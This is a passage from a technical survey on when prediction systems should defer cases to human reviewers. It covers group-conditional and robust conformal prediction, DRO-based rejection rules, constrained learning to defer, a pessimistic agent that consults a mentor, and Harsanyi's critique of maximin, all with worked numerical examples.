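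A patient can be under 25, female and diabetic at once, but Mondrian prediction doesn't allow groups to overlap. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) compares the alternatives. Barber and colleagues' method handles overlap but can produce very large sets. A more practical approach sums contributions from all of a patient's groups to set that patient's cut-off. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantees to groups whose membership is uncertain or depends on the label.

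### Allowing for changes in the cases

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Robust conformal prediction drops that assumption and takes the worst case over a ball of distributions, as DRO does in training. *Robust Validation* (2020) shows that, for an f-divergence ball, this amounts to ordinary conformal prediction with a higher coverage target.

The adjustment is simplest for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. According to *When Environments Shift* (2026), a shift of size r can lower coverage by at most r. If the rare group grows from 1% to 5% of cases, the distance is at most 0.04, so an operator who wants 90% coverage has to calibrate for 94%. A 99% target would require calibrating for 103%, which means returning every label and deferring every case. Robust conformal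 prediction therefore works for small shifts and moderate targets, but it can't protect a population made up entirely of the rare group.

Two refinements make better use of the allowance. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) estimates changes in the inputs from unlabelled new cases and uses the ball only for changes in how the label depends on the input, which unlabelled cases can't reveal. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) allows every score to change slightly and a small share of scores to change by any amount. The slight changes make the prediction sets larger, but only the arbitrarily large ones require a stricter coverage target.

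### Rejection rules derived from DRO

Soen, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios*, derive a deferral rule by reversing DRO's adversary. They look for the nearby distribution on which a trained model does best, and defer the cases to which that distribution gives little weight. If L(x) is the model's expected loss on input x, the ideal distribution Q solves

$$\min_{Q} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[L(x)] + \lambda D(Q\,\|\,P)$$

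With Kullback–Leibler divergence, the weight on each case is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-L(x)/\lambda}$$

where Z makes the weights average 1. The system defers when ρ(x) is at or below a cut-off τ. Replacing the minus sign in the exponent with a plus, and adjusting Z, gives the weights of the DRO adversary.

In the banded example, the pooled error rates are 0.8%, 10.3% and 39.5% for the high-, middle- and low-confidence bands. With λ = 0.1, the ideal distribution gives these bands weights of 1.08, 0.42 and 0.02, so a cut-off of 0.5 defers the middle and low bands. The DRO adversary gives them weights of 0.47, 1.20 and 22.4.

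Since ρ falls as L rises, a cut-off on ρ is equivalent to a cut-off on expected loss. Soen and colleagues prove that their Kullback–Leibler rule can reproduce Chow's rule if the model's probabilities are correct. Under Chow's rule, a classical result, a system should defer whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the penalty for deferring.

Despite its origin in DRO, the rule doesn't automatically protect a rare group. The 60 high-confidence rare cases get a weight of 1.08 when losses are estimated by confidence band alone, so the machine answers them. Estimating losses by both band and group lowers their weight to below 0.01, and the system defers them. In practice, Soen and colleagues estimate the loss from the model's own recalibrated probabilities, so a group on which the model is confidently wrong gets a low estimated loss. Their rule matched or beat most alternatives on three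 datasets, but they measured only overall accuracy and coverage.

*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) extends the idea to joint distributions over inputs and labels. The method must average over the labels because the correct label is unknown when the system decides.

Chow's rule also shows when a worst-case principle is unnecessary. Suppose the group is visible, reviewers are always right, and a review costs between 0.51% and 10% of the cost of an error. Answering the common group's high band and deferring the other 1,100 cases then gives the lowest average cost, and separate thresholds lead to the same decisions. In this example, the average-cost and worst-group-error criteria lead to different actions only when the group is hidden.

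### Learning to defer under constraints

Learning to defer optimises the combined decisions of the machine and the reviewer. If r is 1 for a deferred case and 0 otherwise, the loss on that case is

$$\ell_{\text{def}} = r\,\ell_{H} + (1-r)\,\ell_{AI}$$

where ℓ_H is the reviewer's loss and ℓ_AI the machine's. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, minimise its average subject to constraints, such as a maximum share of cases for reviewers, equal rates of positive decisions across groups, or a maximum error rate for one class.

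They choose the classifier and the deferral rule together, because the combined system can be unfair even when the machine and the reviewer are each fair. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of cases in both groups, but never on the same case. If the system defers the cases the machine gets wrong in group A and the cases the reviewer gets wrong in group B, it makes no errors in A and has a 20% error rate in B.

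Charusaie and Samadi prove that finding the best yes-or-no deferral rule under a limit on reviewers' time is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. The problem is like packing a bag, since each kind of case takes up a fixed amount of the reviewers' time and prevents a certain number of errors. It becomes much easier if the system can defer some kinds of case at random, say half the time. When reviewers' time is the only constraint, the best rule defers a case if the reviewer's expected advantage over the machine exceeds a fixed threshold, and randomises if the two are equal. In tests on COMPAS and US census data, their method violated its fairness constraints less than the baselines did.

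A limit on each group's *final* error rate fits the same framework and can require far fewer reviews. If reviewers are wrong on 3% of cases and the limit is 5% in each group, the common group needs no reviews, since the machine's overall error rate there is 2.1%. The rare group meets the limit if reviewers take all its high- and low-confidence cases and about half of the middle band. This takes about 88 reviews in total instead of 1,100. But about 210 final errors remain, compared with 78 under separate 1% thresholds, because the looser limit allows all the common group's errors.

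Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, let the operator fix the share of each group that the machine answers. They minimise errors while requiring equal rates of positive decisions across groups among the answered cases. The best rule defers when the estimated probability of a positive label falls within a range whose centre and width depend on the group. Adjusting an existing classifier this way requires only unlabelled cases from each group.

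However, fixing the share of answered cases does not limit the error rate. If the machine had to answer 90% of both groups in the banded example, it would answer 90 rare cases instead of 60 and make about 37 errors on them instead of 30. Schreuder and Chzhen note that an operator can choose a lower share for a disadvantaged group, but they warn that this assumes accurate and fair reviewers.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

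The worst case can also range over theories of how the world works. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that acts over time and can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a person. The agent keeps a probability for each of many world-models, which predict what its actions will lead to. It takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds β, and follows the policy whose lowest expected reward among those models is highest:

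$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} \; V_\nu^{\pi}$$

V is the expected reward of policy π in world-model ν, and M^β is the set of world-models the agent considers. With the sign reversed, this is the minimax form of DRO, except that the adversary chooses a world-model instead of a group. Only one of these models is true, and the set reflects the agent's uncertainty about which, whereas in group DRO all the groups exist and only their proportions vary.

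For example, suppose three world-models have probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%. A familiar action earns 0.6 in all of them, while a new one earns 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The new action has the higher average reward, 0.82. With β = 0.8, the agent considers only the first model and takes the new action. With β = 0.95, it considers the first two and takes the familiar action, because its worst reward is 0.6 and the new action's is 0.1.

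To decide whether to defer, the agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random according to their probabilities, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn. It defers if this reward exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount. If the mentor would earn 0.8, the pessimistic value is 0.6, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers 10% of the time. It always defers if its pessimistic value is zero.

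Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their main safety result covers events that have never happened, which the designers don't have to describe. For any such event, within certain limits on complexity, some world-model agrees with the true one until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. No observation before the event can refute it. If β is high enough to keep this model in the set, causing the event has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers.

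The probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the initial probability of that warning model. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be one in a hundred million. The agent also requires too much computation to run except in very simple settings, and the proofs don't limit how long it may take to match the mentor. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. If the set of world-models is too large, every action can look worthless and the agent can end up leaving every decision to the mentor, much as a single strict threshold defers all 10,000 cases.

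### Harsanyi's objection

The minimax form has a counterpart in political philosophy. John Rawls argued that people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it would use maximin, which picks the option with the best worst outcome. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi objected that maximin ignores probabilities. In one of his examples, someone with a tedious job in New York could take a much better one in Chicago but would have to fly there. The worst outcome is a fatal crash, so under maximin the person should stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone in a society would choose the option with the highest average welfare.

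A person with an equal chance of being any of the 10,000 cases would face a 1.1% risk of a wrong final decision under the pooled limit and a 3% risk if reviewers handled everything. On Harsanyi's view, accepting the higher risk merely to protect against being one of the 60 high-confidence rare cases would be irrational. Separate thresholds would lower the risk to 0.8%, so his objection applies mainly when group membership is unknown.

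Rawls replied that maximin suits only situations in which probabilities are unreliable, the guaranteed minimum is satisfactory, and the other options could have intolerable outcomes. The first condition also matters for a worst-group threshold, which throws away useful information by ignoring group sizes if an operator has good estimates of each group's size and error rate. But when the future mix of cases is unknown, the threshold is useful because a limit that holds in every group also holds for every mix of those groups.

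One can also deny that a group's size is a probability in the relevant sense, since the young patients in Barber and colleagues' example already know which group they are in. This reply is strongest when the same people stay in the group and bear its errors repeatedly. It is weaker for a group such as blurred photographs, because anyone's next picture might be blurred, so the average over groups is closer to the risk each person faces.

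### Harm, noise and different limits

The group with the highest error rate may not suffer the most harm. Suppose a system that sorts skin photographs has a 10% error rate in one group, where an error means retaking the picture, and a 2% error rate in another, where an error delays cancer treatment. If the delay is 50 times as harmful as retaking the picture, the average harm per case is ten times as high in the group with the lower error rate.

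A noisy group with little at stake can also determine the threshold for everyone. Suppose a single threshold must keep the error rate in each group to at most 1%. If 5% of the answers about blurred holiday photographs are wrong at every confidence level, the system has to defer every case, including all the medical ones. Limiting excess risk instead, which subtracts the lowest achievable error, would stop this group from setting the threshold. But errors that no model can avoid are still a good reason to defer if the reviewer can predict the outcome better, for example a doctor who can examine the patient.

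Choosing groups by the stakes answers part of the objection. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examined predictions of how Alzheimer's disease progresses. Prediction ranges that met their coverage target overall fell short in the highest-risk subgroup in 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, model and target. The shortfall was concentrated in groups at clinical risk. Common demographic groups, such as men, had about the intended coverage, so an audit by sex alone would have missed the patients for whom the ranges were least reliable.

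The limit can also differ between groups. If an error in group g costs c_g and the operator will accept an average harm of h per answered case, the limit becomes

$$R_g(t) \le \alpha_g = \frac{h}{c_g}$$

With h = 0.1, the photograph group gets a limit of 10% and the cancer group one of 0.2%. A noisy group with little at stake no longer determines the threshold for everyone. But showing with 95% confidence that a group meets the 0.2% limit takes 1,497 cases without an error, so the groups with the most at stake also need the most data. Someone also has to put a number on the harm of a delayed diagnosis, and the threshold depends on that number.

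A blend of average and worst-group risk, like the one Ramesh and colleagues used for training, does not give the worst group strict priority. Let χ be the weight on the worst group's final error rate and 1 − χ the weight on the average. When the rare group is hidden, the operator in the banded example chooses between the pooled limit, with an average of 1.1% and a worst rate of 31.2%, and full deferral, with 3% for both. If only errors count, full deferral is better once χ exceeds about 6%. If each review counts as a twentieth of an error, χ has to exceed about 21%. The operator therefore has to set a weight for reviewers' time as well as for the worst group.

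The operator can also keep an average target and add a limit on the worst outcomes. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look for the cheapest way to involve human reviewers that meets a target for average reliability and, optionally, a limit on a tail measure such as CVaR, then test it on held-out cases. When they compared AI agents auditing patient records, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time on its own and Sonnet 5 72.5%, but reaching a 76% target required human review of 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 29.6% for Sonnet 5. Average accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much deferral a target will require.

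A limit on CVaR is useful only if the loss reflects how serious each error is, because with 0-or-1 losses CVaR depends only on the overall error rate. With graded losses, the limit can rule out a policy that occasionally misses a cancer, even if the policy makes few errors overall.
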